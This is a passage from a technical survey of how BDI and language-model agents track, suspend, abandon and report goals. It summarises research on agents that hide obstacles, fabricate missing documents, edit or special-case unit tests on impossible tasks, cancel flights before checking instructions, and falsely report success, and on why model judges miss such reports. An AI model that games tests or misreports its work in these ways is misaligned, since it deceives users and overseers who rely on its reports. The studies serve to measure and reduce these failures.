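- A higher goal that it served has succeeded or failed.
- The goal is stuck, no goal between it and some higher goal offers an alternative, and the higher goal does.
- The goal belongs to a planning goal for which the planner finds no solution.

Under Sardina and Padgham's rule, the agent tries alternatives for the lowest goal first, which preserves as much as possible of what it has already done. But the rule doesn't account for how much time or effort each alternative takes. If the agent had another plan for buying soda at a shop across town, it would walk past the water and go there. The rule keeps an agent from persisting with a stuck subgoal, but the agent may still pursue one that has come to take more time or effort than necessary.

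### Suspending, dropping and aborting a goal

An agent with several goals needs options besides pursuing a goal or deleting it. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) extends CAN with a detailed account of the states a goal can be in and the operations that move it between them. These operations include suspending, resuming, dropping and aborting, and they apply to both maintenance goals and achievement goals.

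A robot's goal of fetching a beer becomes active when its owner asks for one, and the robot starts on a plan. If its battery runs low, the robot can suspend the goal while it recharges, keeping the goal but not acting on it. When it resumes, the old plan may no longer fit, because somebody may have moved the beer or already served it, so the robot should recheck the conditions before taking the next step. Suspension is also appropriate when the shop has sold out for the day, because the goal is only temporarily out of reach.

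Now suppose the owner cancels the request while the robot is standing at the open fridge with a bottle in its gripper. Deleting the goal would leave the door open and the bottle in the gripper. To abort the errand properly, the robot has to deal with several things:

- **Subgoals.** The robot must also stop whatever it is doing only for the sake of the beer, such as looking for a glass. Khan and Lespérance build this into the goals themselves. They store a subgoal ψ of a goal φ as ψ ∧ φ, so that dropping φ removes the subgoal too.
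- **Effects on the world.** The robot has to put the bottle back and then close the door, in that order.
- **Requests under way.** If it has asked another robot to bring a glass, it has to cancel that request or be ready to receive the glass.
- **Its own records.** It should delete notes that apply only to this attempt, such as which shelves it has searched.

Jason's `.dropGoal` does not run a clean-up plan for the goal it removes. When it is called with `false`, the interpreter creates a failure event for the larger plan, and a programmer can attach the clean-up to that event. When it is called with `true`, the interpreter creates no such event, so a robot that stops an errand because its owner has changed their mind may leave the fridge open. The robot should check that the door is closed before it reports the errand as cancelled.

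### Language-model agents that hide an obstacle

Most agents built on language models have no explicit failure condition, only the model's own judgement and a limit on steps. Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed 42 modern systems in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* and found that some of the older mechanisms had reappeared, but they list the combination of lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them among the remaining gaps.

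In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what such agents do when they cannot carry out a task. They wrote 200 tasks that involve reading, searching for or downloading documents, and put an obstacle in each. The users' instructions were ordinary and did not encourage lying. An agent counted as honest if it mentioned the obstacle or said where its answer really came from, even if it went on to guess. The table shows how often 11 models did neither.

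| Obstacle | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file are broken | 62.5% | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| There is no download tool | 72.1% | 30.0% | 97.5% |
| The document does not exist online | 60.7% | 0.0% | 82.5% |

The figures in the row with the similar file are for agents that used it in place of the requested one without saying so. When the document did not exist, agents invented it and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases on average, without any hint that it was fake. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem in these tasks, but did not in 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools.

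The agents' logs often contained clear evidence of the obstacle. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, got the result "None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues define deception as a final report that makes the run look more successful than it was. This definition covers the harm to the user but does not require an intention to deceive. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have affected its own scores.

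In a follow-up test of three models, hidden failures fell from between 87.5% and 95% to between 47.5% and 72.5% when the agents no longer had to answer in a fixed format. A fixed format such as multiple choice may have no option for "I could not open the file". Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but between 25% and 50% of failures remained hidden.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, also gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Hidden failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tools were broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. The download tasks also asked for an analysis of the document, which an agent could submit instead of admitting failure. In a separate test without the analysis, all three models reported failed downloads more often, although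 one improved by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Passing tests that contradict the task

In other experiments, the agent has all the tools it needs, but no honest solution exists. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the unit tests in programming tasks, which are small programs that check the code, so that they contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents are told to follow the specification and to stop and explain if they find a faulty test, so any solution that passes all the tests violates the instructions.

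GPT-5 passed the tests in 76% of one-off tasks and 54% of conflicting tasks derived from SWE-bench software problems. It passed them in only 2.9% of the simpler one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some agents edited the tests, although Zhong and colleagues had forbidden it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often a function had run and changed its answer accordingly, or redefined what it meant for two values to be equal.

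The instruction to stop had a large effect on the simpler problems. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version was 92% under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. The strict instruction made less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, where the rate was 54%, compared with 66% under a looser one.

Zhong and colleagues got better results there by letting agents end the task at once with a request for human intervention. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, feasible tasks fell slightly. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on having no accepted way to stop.

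Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less often. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of the model's *System Card* (2026), gives cheating rates for it and for the older Opus 4.6. The system card's tests differ from ImpossibleBench, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Test and instruction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
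|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no special instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding, told not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer use, neutral instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Impossible computer use, told not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The instruction not to cheat helped Mythos Preview in both settings. In the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

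### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An agent can also waste effort on an impossible task without cheating. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) distinguishes agents that stop as soon as they can know that a task is infeasible, those that stop only after further useless steps, and those that continue until their budget runs out.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail to recognise that they lack a necessary tool. They ran several models on feasible tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. Human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the resulting 1,036 tasks to be infeasible. The instructions told each agent to judge feasibility first and to stop if a required tool was missing. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5.5 continued least often, in 23.5% of cases, and the much smaller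 Qwen3.5-9B continued most often, in 73.9%. Runs that continued used two to five times as much text as runs that stopped early.

Having one model plan the task and another carry it out helped, and the best pair continued in only 2.6% of cases. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the abilities a task requires before execution begins, which exposes a missing tool. In their results, the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor.

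A low rate of continuing doesn't show that an agent is good, because an agent that refused every task would score perfectly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ by a single change. The agent should act on one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The change makes that second task impossible, for instance by removing a tool, or makes it ambiguous or too risky. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

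The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models proceeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back correctly more often (79.0%) than it proceeded correctly (76.5%). Some of its failures on tasks where it should have proceeded may have come from difficulty with the tools instead of excessive caution.

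Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, partly attribute agents' failure to stop to the way developers evaluate them. Tests that count only completed tasks give an agent no credit for recognising that it should not have proceeded, so they favour agents that always press on. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back, while the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly at holding back.

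Late recognition is especially harmful when the agent has already done something it cannot undo. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs where agents should have held back, they carried out the action and then told the user they had declined. In another 17.8%, they did not take the critical action but never said they were declining, so the user could not tell that a decision was needed.

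A separate check before the agent starts can prevent some of this. The check in *CURA* stopped 20 of 27 impossible tasks and refused no feasible ones. The agent attempted the other seven, at 2.8 times the average cost, and claimed each time that it had completed the task.

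## How language-model agents come to report finished steps as success

A CAN interpreter ends a goal only when its success condition `s` or failure condition `f` is true. The harness around a language model usually ends a run when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the goal has been achieved.

### When the loop stops

In the Codex loop that Bolin describes, the harness ends the turn when the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call, whatever the message says. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but a question to the user or an admission that the agent could not write the file would also end the turn. The loop does not check whether the file exists. It also has no success condition to test, because the user's request is only text in the history, which the model has to interpret.

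The model can check the file before it writes the closing message, but this step is optional. Unless the product adds a separate check, the loop stops in the same way whether or not the model has checked. This resembles van Riemsdijk and colleagues' procedural goal, whose success condition `succeeded(g)` becomes true when the plan ends. In a language-model agent, the model also decides when the plan has ended and how to describe the result.

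Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on a signal from the model. The OpenAI and Claude agent kits stop when a reply contains no tool calls, smolagents when the model calls a tool named `final_answer`, and CAMEL when it finds the text `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. Three frameworks use their own program logic to decide, and the documentation for the last was inconclusive. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so the proportion may differ among other frameworks.

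Some programs then record the end of the loop as success. In OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. A separate status, `STUCK`, exists for agents that cannot proceed, but a model that just stops calling tools partway through the task does not receive it. The web agent in *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (2026) writes `SUCCESS` in its output whenever it ends normally with a final response, and `FAIL` when the program crashes. Its documentation explains this, but a person who reads only the output file could easily think the label shows whether the task was achieved.

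A model that stops may not believe it has finished. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under the rule that a reply without tool calls ends the turn, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted.

### From a successful call to a finished task

A transcript mostly records what the tools returned. To conclude from it that the task is done, an agent has to make three inferences, and each can be wrong.

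| Evidence | Conclusion | How the conclusion can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The call returned without an error. | The step worked. | The tool did nothing, or did something else. |
| Every step worked. | The plan is complete. | The agent left out a step. |
| The plan is complete. | The goal is achieved. | The plan was wrong, or the situation changed. |

*SilentProbe* (2026) documents commercial data services that make the first inference unsafe. One job-search service accepts `part_time` and `temporary` as job types. If an agent asks for `internship`, which the service does not recognise, the service returns no results and the code for a successful request. An agent that trusts the code will tell its user that there are no internships.

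*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls this an unsignalled failure, as opposed to a signalled one such as a timeout or an error code. In its experiments, whether the failure was signalled accounted for almost all the variation in how models handled failed calls. The fault can also lie outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, reports that the software between an agent and a database can drop a qualification, such as the species that a result applies to, while the call still works.

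Coding agents provide examples of the other two inferences. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". Every step worked, but the pull request didn't change, because it followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository and the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main one. Another agent had to replace text fields with a dropdown list. It changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and reported that all changes were in place, although two other controls on the same page still used text fields.

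Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success. In 56 of these, the agent treated a partial result as proof that the whole task had succeeded.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, found nine final reports that were contradicted by the records of their runs. All nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

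### An agent that logs itself out

In a published run on a practice website, an agent achieved its goal, undid it and then reported success. The agent, which used Llama-3.3-70B, had to log in with a username and password. The experimenter counted the task as achieved if the page showed a "Logout" link at the end.

| Step | Action | The agent's explanation | Logged in afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
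| 1 | Types the username | The form needs a username. | No |
| 2 | Types the password | The form needs a password. | No |
| 3 | Clicks "Login" | Both fields are filled in. | Yes |
| 4 | Clicks "Logout" | "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login." | No |
| End | Reports success | "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." | No |

At step 4 the agent had the right evidence and drew the right conclusion, but it clicked the link instead of stopping. The click logged the agent out and brought back the login link, which the agent then cited as proof of the same conclusion.

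If the goal had been declarative, with `s` defined as "the page shows a Logout link", CAN's check rule would have ended the goal after step 3. A single test at the end would also have shown the failure. Without a fixed condition, the agent could accept any visible link as evidence of success.

The same agent made this mistake in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% across sessions. An agent using another model, Mistral Small, saw the same link after step 3 and stopped. When the experimenter put three harmless links above the logout link, the failures disappeared in 26 runs. The agent had probably been choosing the extra link by its position on the page, so the change protected the login without teaching the agent when to stop.

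*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two similar cases, in which an agent gave a final answer that contradicted something then visible on the page. In one, the page showed the status "pending". The researchers attribute both cases to a failure to check the page after acting. They selected the cases as illustrations, so these do not show how common the problem is.

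### How often customer-service agents report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in two public collections of runs. The larger contains 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent changes flights, refunds orders or repairs phone connections for a simulated customer. A script checks whether each run reached the required final state. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across all eight models, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

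To classify the failures, Advani searched each agent's last message for two sets of phrases: claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". Advani labelled a run a false success if the message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with these labels in 91.5% of cases.

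| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. In total, there were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Advani gives the range for airline and retail as 45–48% in some places and 44–52% in others.

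The share of success reports that are false is more useful to a customer who has just received one. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims were false (7%), and the share was about 12% for airline and retail together.

The phrases do not show which claim was false. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a new delivery address, and the agent arranges only the refund. The run fails, and the closing message "your refund has been processed" is true but leaves out the address. Advani's method would still label the run a false success. The customer may be misled either way, but leaving out half of a request is a different mistake from reporting a refund that was never made.

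In telecom, where the figure is low, the simulated customer can also act and check the result, for instance by testing the phone. In the other two domains, only the agent can change the records. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false reports, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain allows it and that domain has just 15 false successes. The tasks also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues count 20 telecom tasks in which the agent should hand the customer over to a person, and a message announcing a handover matches Advani's phrases for honest failure.

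GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked rather than to check whether it had. A model with a higher percentage may still mislead customers less often than the others if it rarely fails.

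### Agents that record their own verdict

Advani's second collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents do tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end, an agent can write `success` or `fail` into a database, so Advani does not have to infer its verdict from phrases. Separate tests check whether the agent completed the task.

Two of the four agent designs in the collection wrote `success` every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded these designs, along with runs in which the agent stopped without giving a verdict. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. The other two designs wrote `success` 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

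These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all released in 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The behaviour behind the false reports may change more slowly. When agents falsely reported success, they had tended to make many requests to read information, such as a list of payments, and none that changed anything. When they correctly reported failure, they had more often tried repeatedly to make a change, such as placing an order. An agent that tries to place an order can receive an error, but one that only looks at the shopping cart gets a normal response to every call.

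False success also made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks, at 88.2% on the lowest level of difficulty and 70.1% on the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

### Why another model may not notice

A company could use a second language model to read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of the tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

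| Judge | Whole transcript | Best version of the transcript or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640, without the agent's last message |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573, whole transcript |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554, without the agent's last message |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545, without any of the agent's messages |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.538, with a checklist |

No judge exceeded 0.65, even when Advani supplied the full task specification, including the expected actions. The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that recognised both kinds of run as failures would score about 0.5, so these judges tended to rate admitted failures as more suspect than false claims of success. All five judges were released in 2024 or 2025, and newer models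 may do better.

Simple text classifiers did better at telling false successes from real ones. They learn from labelled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of each kind of run, without understanding the task. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.849. A neural network with 184 million parameters scored about the same, at 0.827.

Advani also compares what a human reviewer would find by reading the 10% of runs that look most suspicious. The classifier's selection would contain 72% of all false successes and the best judge's only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The number of false successes in the selection can be calculated in two ways, so

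share found × share of all runs that are false successes = share selected × share of the selection that is correct

Half of the runs the classifier selected were false successes, so false successes made up 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, of the runs it examined. For the judge, 58% of the selected runs were false successes, and the same calculation gives about 45%, so its sample evidently had a far higher proportion of them. Even a perfect judge that selected 10% of that sample could have found only about 22% of its false successes. The classifier's lead in AUROC still holds, because AUROC does not depend on this proportion.

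The classifiers detect patterns of wording and don't check the state of the database. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.70. In Advani's test, half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. It can help a company choose which runs to inspect, but someone still has to check whether the refund exists.

On AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for a classifier that uses only the sequence of calls. Both figures measure how well the method separates false successes from honest failures, and the sample contains no real successes. A judge that correctly labelled every run a failure would score about 0.5, and the agent's own entry in the database already separates the two groups. The figures therefore do not measure how well either method would find false successes among real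 ones.

### Scoring the world and the report separately

Most tests give a robot one score per task, which hides whether it failed to act or failed to judge the result. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called VIGIL that gives two scores. An agent moves through a simulated house, sees one camera image at a time, and is not told whether its actions worked. To succeed, it must end the episode with a report, such as `success`, `fail`, `on` or `open`, which a program compares with the hidden state of the house.

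For an episode τ, let *s*_T be the state of the house at the end, *G* the goal, and *a*_T the agent's last action. (The letter *s* here stands for a state, not a success condition.) The two scores are:

```
W(τ) = 1 if  s_T ⊨ G,  and 0 otherwise

B(τ) = 1 if  s_T ⊨ G  and  a_T = report  and  match(report_T, s_T),
       and 0 otherwise
```

*W* measures whether the house ended up in the right state, and *B* also requires a correct report. Averaged over many episodes, *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not correctly report it.

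Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes. The table shows five of them.

| Model | *W* | *B* | Gap | Most common reporting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | False report, 24.6% of episodes |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | False report, 54.0% |
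| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | False report, 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but their scores for *B* differ by 19.7 percentage points. Doubao correctly reported 92% of the goals it reached and InternVL only 44%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it never reported. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movements around the house. This is the opposite of false success, but a test that gave only one score would count both as the same failure.

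A model can have a small gap and still make unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had a gap of only 4.1 points because it seldom reached the goal and so had few achievements to overlook, but it made a false report in more than two thirds of episodes.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither approached the object nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues consider two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish: the model may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report as its standard way of ending an episode.

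In another test, the agents were told when an object was too far away or a path was blocked, but not whether the goal held. Gemini's *W* rose by 13.9 points and its *B* by 13.0, so it correctly reported most of the additional goals it reached. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points and its *B* rose by only 0.9. Knowing that an action has failed helps an agent act, but some agents still cannot tell when they have finished.

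### Robot motions that complete without completing the task

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a simulated two-armed robot. The models wrote short programs to perform 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. Nine combinations of model and harness each attempted every task three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded.

The robot's software reports whether the arm carried out a requested motion, which is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 5 controlling it, the robot completed about 75% of its individual actions but succeeded in only 2 of 75 attempts. With Grok 4.6, it completed 81% and succeeded in 9 attempts. If the model misjudges a mug's position, the gripper can move exactly to the requested position, close, and rise without the mug. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot reached the right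 area but did not achieve or maintain the required state.

An agent can end an attempt by calling `done` and stating whether it has succeeded. A hidden program then checks the outcome. These are the results for the failed attempts of the three best combinations:

| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 (15.0%) | 3 |
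| Claude Opus 5 with the researchers' harness | 38 | 14 | 13 (34.2%) | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 (26.8%) | 18 |

Astra made fewer false claims, but the sample is small. It made 3 false claims in 20 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38% for the underlying rate, even if the attempts are treated as independent. Astra also ran in a different harness from either Opus agent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

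The difference between the two Opus agents mostly reflects how often they ran out of time or tool calls before making a claim. Among failed attempts with an explicit claim, Opus's claim was false in 13 of 27 with the researchers' harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, or 48% in both cases. Astra's was false in 3 of 17, or 18%.

Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without the agent reporting success or failure. In the other 146, the agents reported success 74 times and failure 72 times. They were much more accurate after succeeding, wrongly reporting failure only twice.

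### Reporting progress during the work

If agents tended to exaggerate their progress in general, they should also do so halfway through a task. Wang and colleagues tested this in the telecom part of tau2-bench by requiring agents to end every message to the customer with a label stating whether they still needed information, were ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To determine the correct label, they replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. They accepted either of the first two labels before the agent had acted.

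| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The table shows the percentage of correct labels. For the last two models, Wang and colleagues first removed extra formatting that their original scoring program did not accept.

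The older models usually reported an earlier stage than the one they had reached. In the five models that did worst during the work, 82–90% of the wrong but readable labels at that stage named an earlier stage, and 10–18% claimed completion. Astra made no errors during the work, but often did not report that it had finished. Excluding tasks that ended in a handover, there were 42 cases where the task was complete but the customer had not yet said that the problem was gone, and Astra labelled none of them "completed". It may have been waiting for confirmation, though Wang and colleagues warn that their data do not establish this.

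Premature claims of success still do harm when they end the run. In a version of the benchmark without a simulated customer, one agent had to restore an internet connection to at least 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps and called `done()`, which stopped the program.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used scripted conversations in which a step remained unfinished. They withdrew the tool that the step required and assigned the step to another system. This left the models with nothing more to do, although the task was still incomplete, and the share of cases in which they labelled it "completed" rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because the two changes were made together, the result does not isolate the effect of either. Some models may have taken the label to mean "my part is complete", although the instructions defined it as the whole task being finished.

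### Explaining the false reports

The lack of a stored success condition explains why false reports can go unchecked in the loop, but not why some models make so many more of them than others. The agents that logged in to the practice website used the same harness and saw the same page, but only one went on to log out. A written condition also helps only if something compares it with the actual state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better as a judge with the full task specification (0.632) than in its best result without it (0.640).

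Misreading that state must account for some of the errors. In one group of VIGIL's tasks, the agent only has to look at an object and report, for example, whether a lamp is on. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% for *W* on these tasks and 72.0% for *B*. It had nothing to plan or move, so most of the difference must come from reading the image or reporting the result. Misreading is a less convincing explanation when the evidence is plain text, as it was in the logs of Guo and colleagues' study, where agents concealed obstacles on blocked tasks. In Wang and colleagues' scripted conversations, telling a model the correct stage also did not generally fix its progress reports. Most of the errors there were missing labels or unwanted tool calls, so this result is better evidence about failures to report than about false reports.

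A third possibility is that training has taught models to sound successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the later stages of training may reward the appearance of completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion. If training tasks are so easy that a model always does the work it reports, the reward never teaches it the difference. If a model can also earn the reward by convincingly reporting unfinished work as finished, training would favour false reports. The paper does not test this explanation.

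The one-sided errors in *AgentSWE* and *CodeActionBench* seem to support the training explanation, but repeated checking can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent checks its work after each of ten steps, and each check has an independent 5% chance of being wrong in either direction. If the task is unfinished throughout, the agent has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of wrongly concluding at some point that it has succeeded. When it does, it stops and reports success. If the agent fails to recognize that the task is finished, it carries on and checks again, so it usually corrects the error. An agent with no bias would therefore make many false reports of success and few of failure.

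Progress reports during the work avoid this effect, because the agent has to make them whether or not it is about to stop. Errors in these reports mostly went the other way. This is evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, but agents may still exaggerate in closing messages alone, as they would if training rewarded confident endings. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for convincing reports and the other for verified results, and compare their closing messages on tasks that both fail. Advani, Chen and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all compared finished models, which differ in size, training data and developer as well as in how they were rewarded.

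## Adding a completion check to a language-model agent

In spring 2026, coding agents began to offer a `/goal` command that keeps them working until a condition chosen by the user holds. The Codex version came out on 30 April, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, in which a program repeatedly returns an agent to the same task. Claude Code, OpenHands and Nous Research's Hermes agent also have `/goal` commands. An ordinary run ends when the model stops calling tools. When a goal is set, only the current turn ends at that point, and a check determines whether another turn follows.

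### A goal in Claude Code

Anthropic gives "all tests in `test/auth` pass" as an example of a suitable condition. When a user types it after `/goal`, this cycle begins:

1. Claude Code stores the condition and starts a turn immediately, with the condition as the instruction.
2. The working model calls tools until it stops, which ends the turn.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, by default a small and fast one.
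4. The second model, the evaluator, returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

| Verdict | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | It starts another turn and passes the reason to the working model as guidance. |
| Met | It clears the goal and records it in the transcript as achieved. |
| Impossible | It clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason. |

The loop can also stop without a verdict on whether the condition is met. If the working model answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using any tools, Claude Code returns control to the user and leaves the goal set. It clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. After a dropped connection, it retries up to three times and then pauses.

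Claude Code skips the evaluation while a background command is running, so it doesn't evaluate an unfinished test run. After 30 minutes, it prompts the working model to read the command's output and deal with anything that is stuck. Hermes handles this with an extra verdict, `wait`, which has no equivalent in CAN. It suspends the loop until the background process ends or gives a certain signal.

### How far this matches `Goal(s, P, f)`

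| CAN | Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The success condition `s` | The condition typed by the user |
| The plans `P` | Whatever the working model does during a turn |
| The failure condition `f` | The evaluator's own judgement that `s` can never hold |
| The belief base B | The conversation |
| Rule Gtf, which restores the plans | "Not yet met", which starts another turn |
| Rules Gx1 and Gx2, which end the goal | "Met" and "impossible" |

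The main point of agreement is that the end of a turn no longer counts as success.

The first difference is that `s` is a formula in CAN, whereas a `/goal` condition is prose that the evaluator has to interpret. Two evaluations of "the login page works" could reasonably differ. The user also writes no separate `f`, so the evaluator decides what would make the goal impossible, which a CAN programmer has to decide in advance.

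The second break is that the evaluator can judge only what the working model has brought into the conversation, because it runs no commands and opens no files. This evidence consists of tool output, which resembles a Jason belief labelled `percept`, and the model's own account of its work, which resembles a belief labelled `self`. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. The test condition qualifies because the agent runs the tests and their result appears in the conversation.

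CAN tests `s` before the first step and after every change, whereas Claude Code runs a turn first and evaluates only between turns. The agent that logged in to a practice website and then logged itself out could still do both within a single turn. An evaluator could catch the mistake afterwards, but it could not stop the agent as soon as it succeeded.

### What each evaluator has to go on

The products differ most in what their evaluators can inspect.

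| Evaluator | Evidence | Typical error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes's judge | The last 4 KB or so of the agent's latest reply, and a list of its background processes | A claim with nothing behind it |
| The second model in Claude Code or OpenHands | The conversation, including tool output | Evidence that is out of date or covers too little |
| Codex's working model | Whatever it chooses to open or run | An inspection that it cuts short or misreads |
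| A script | The files and programs themselves | Any fault the script does not test for |

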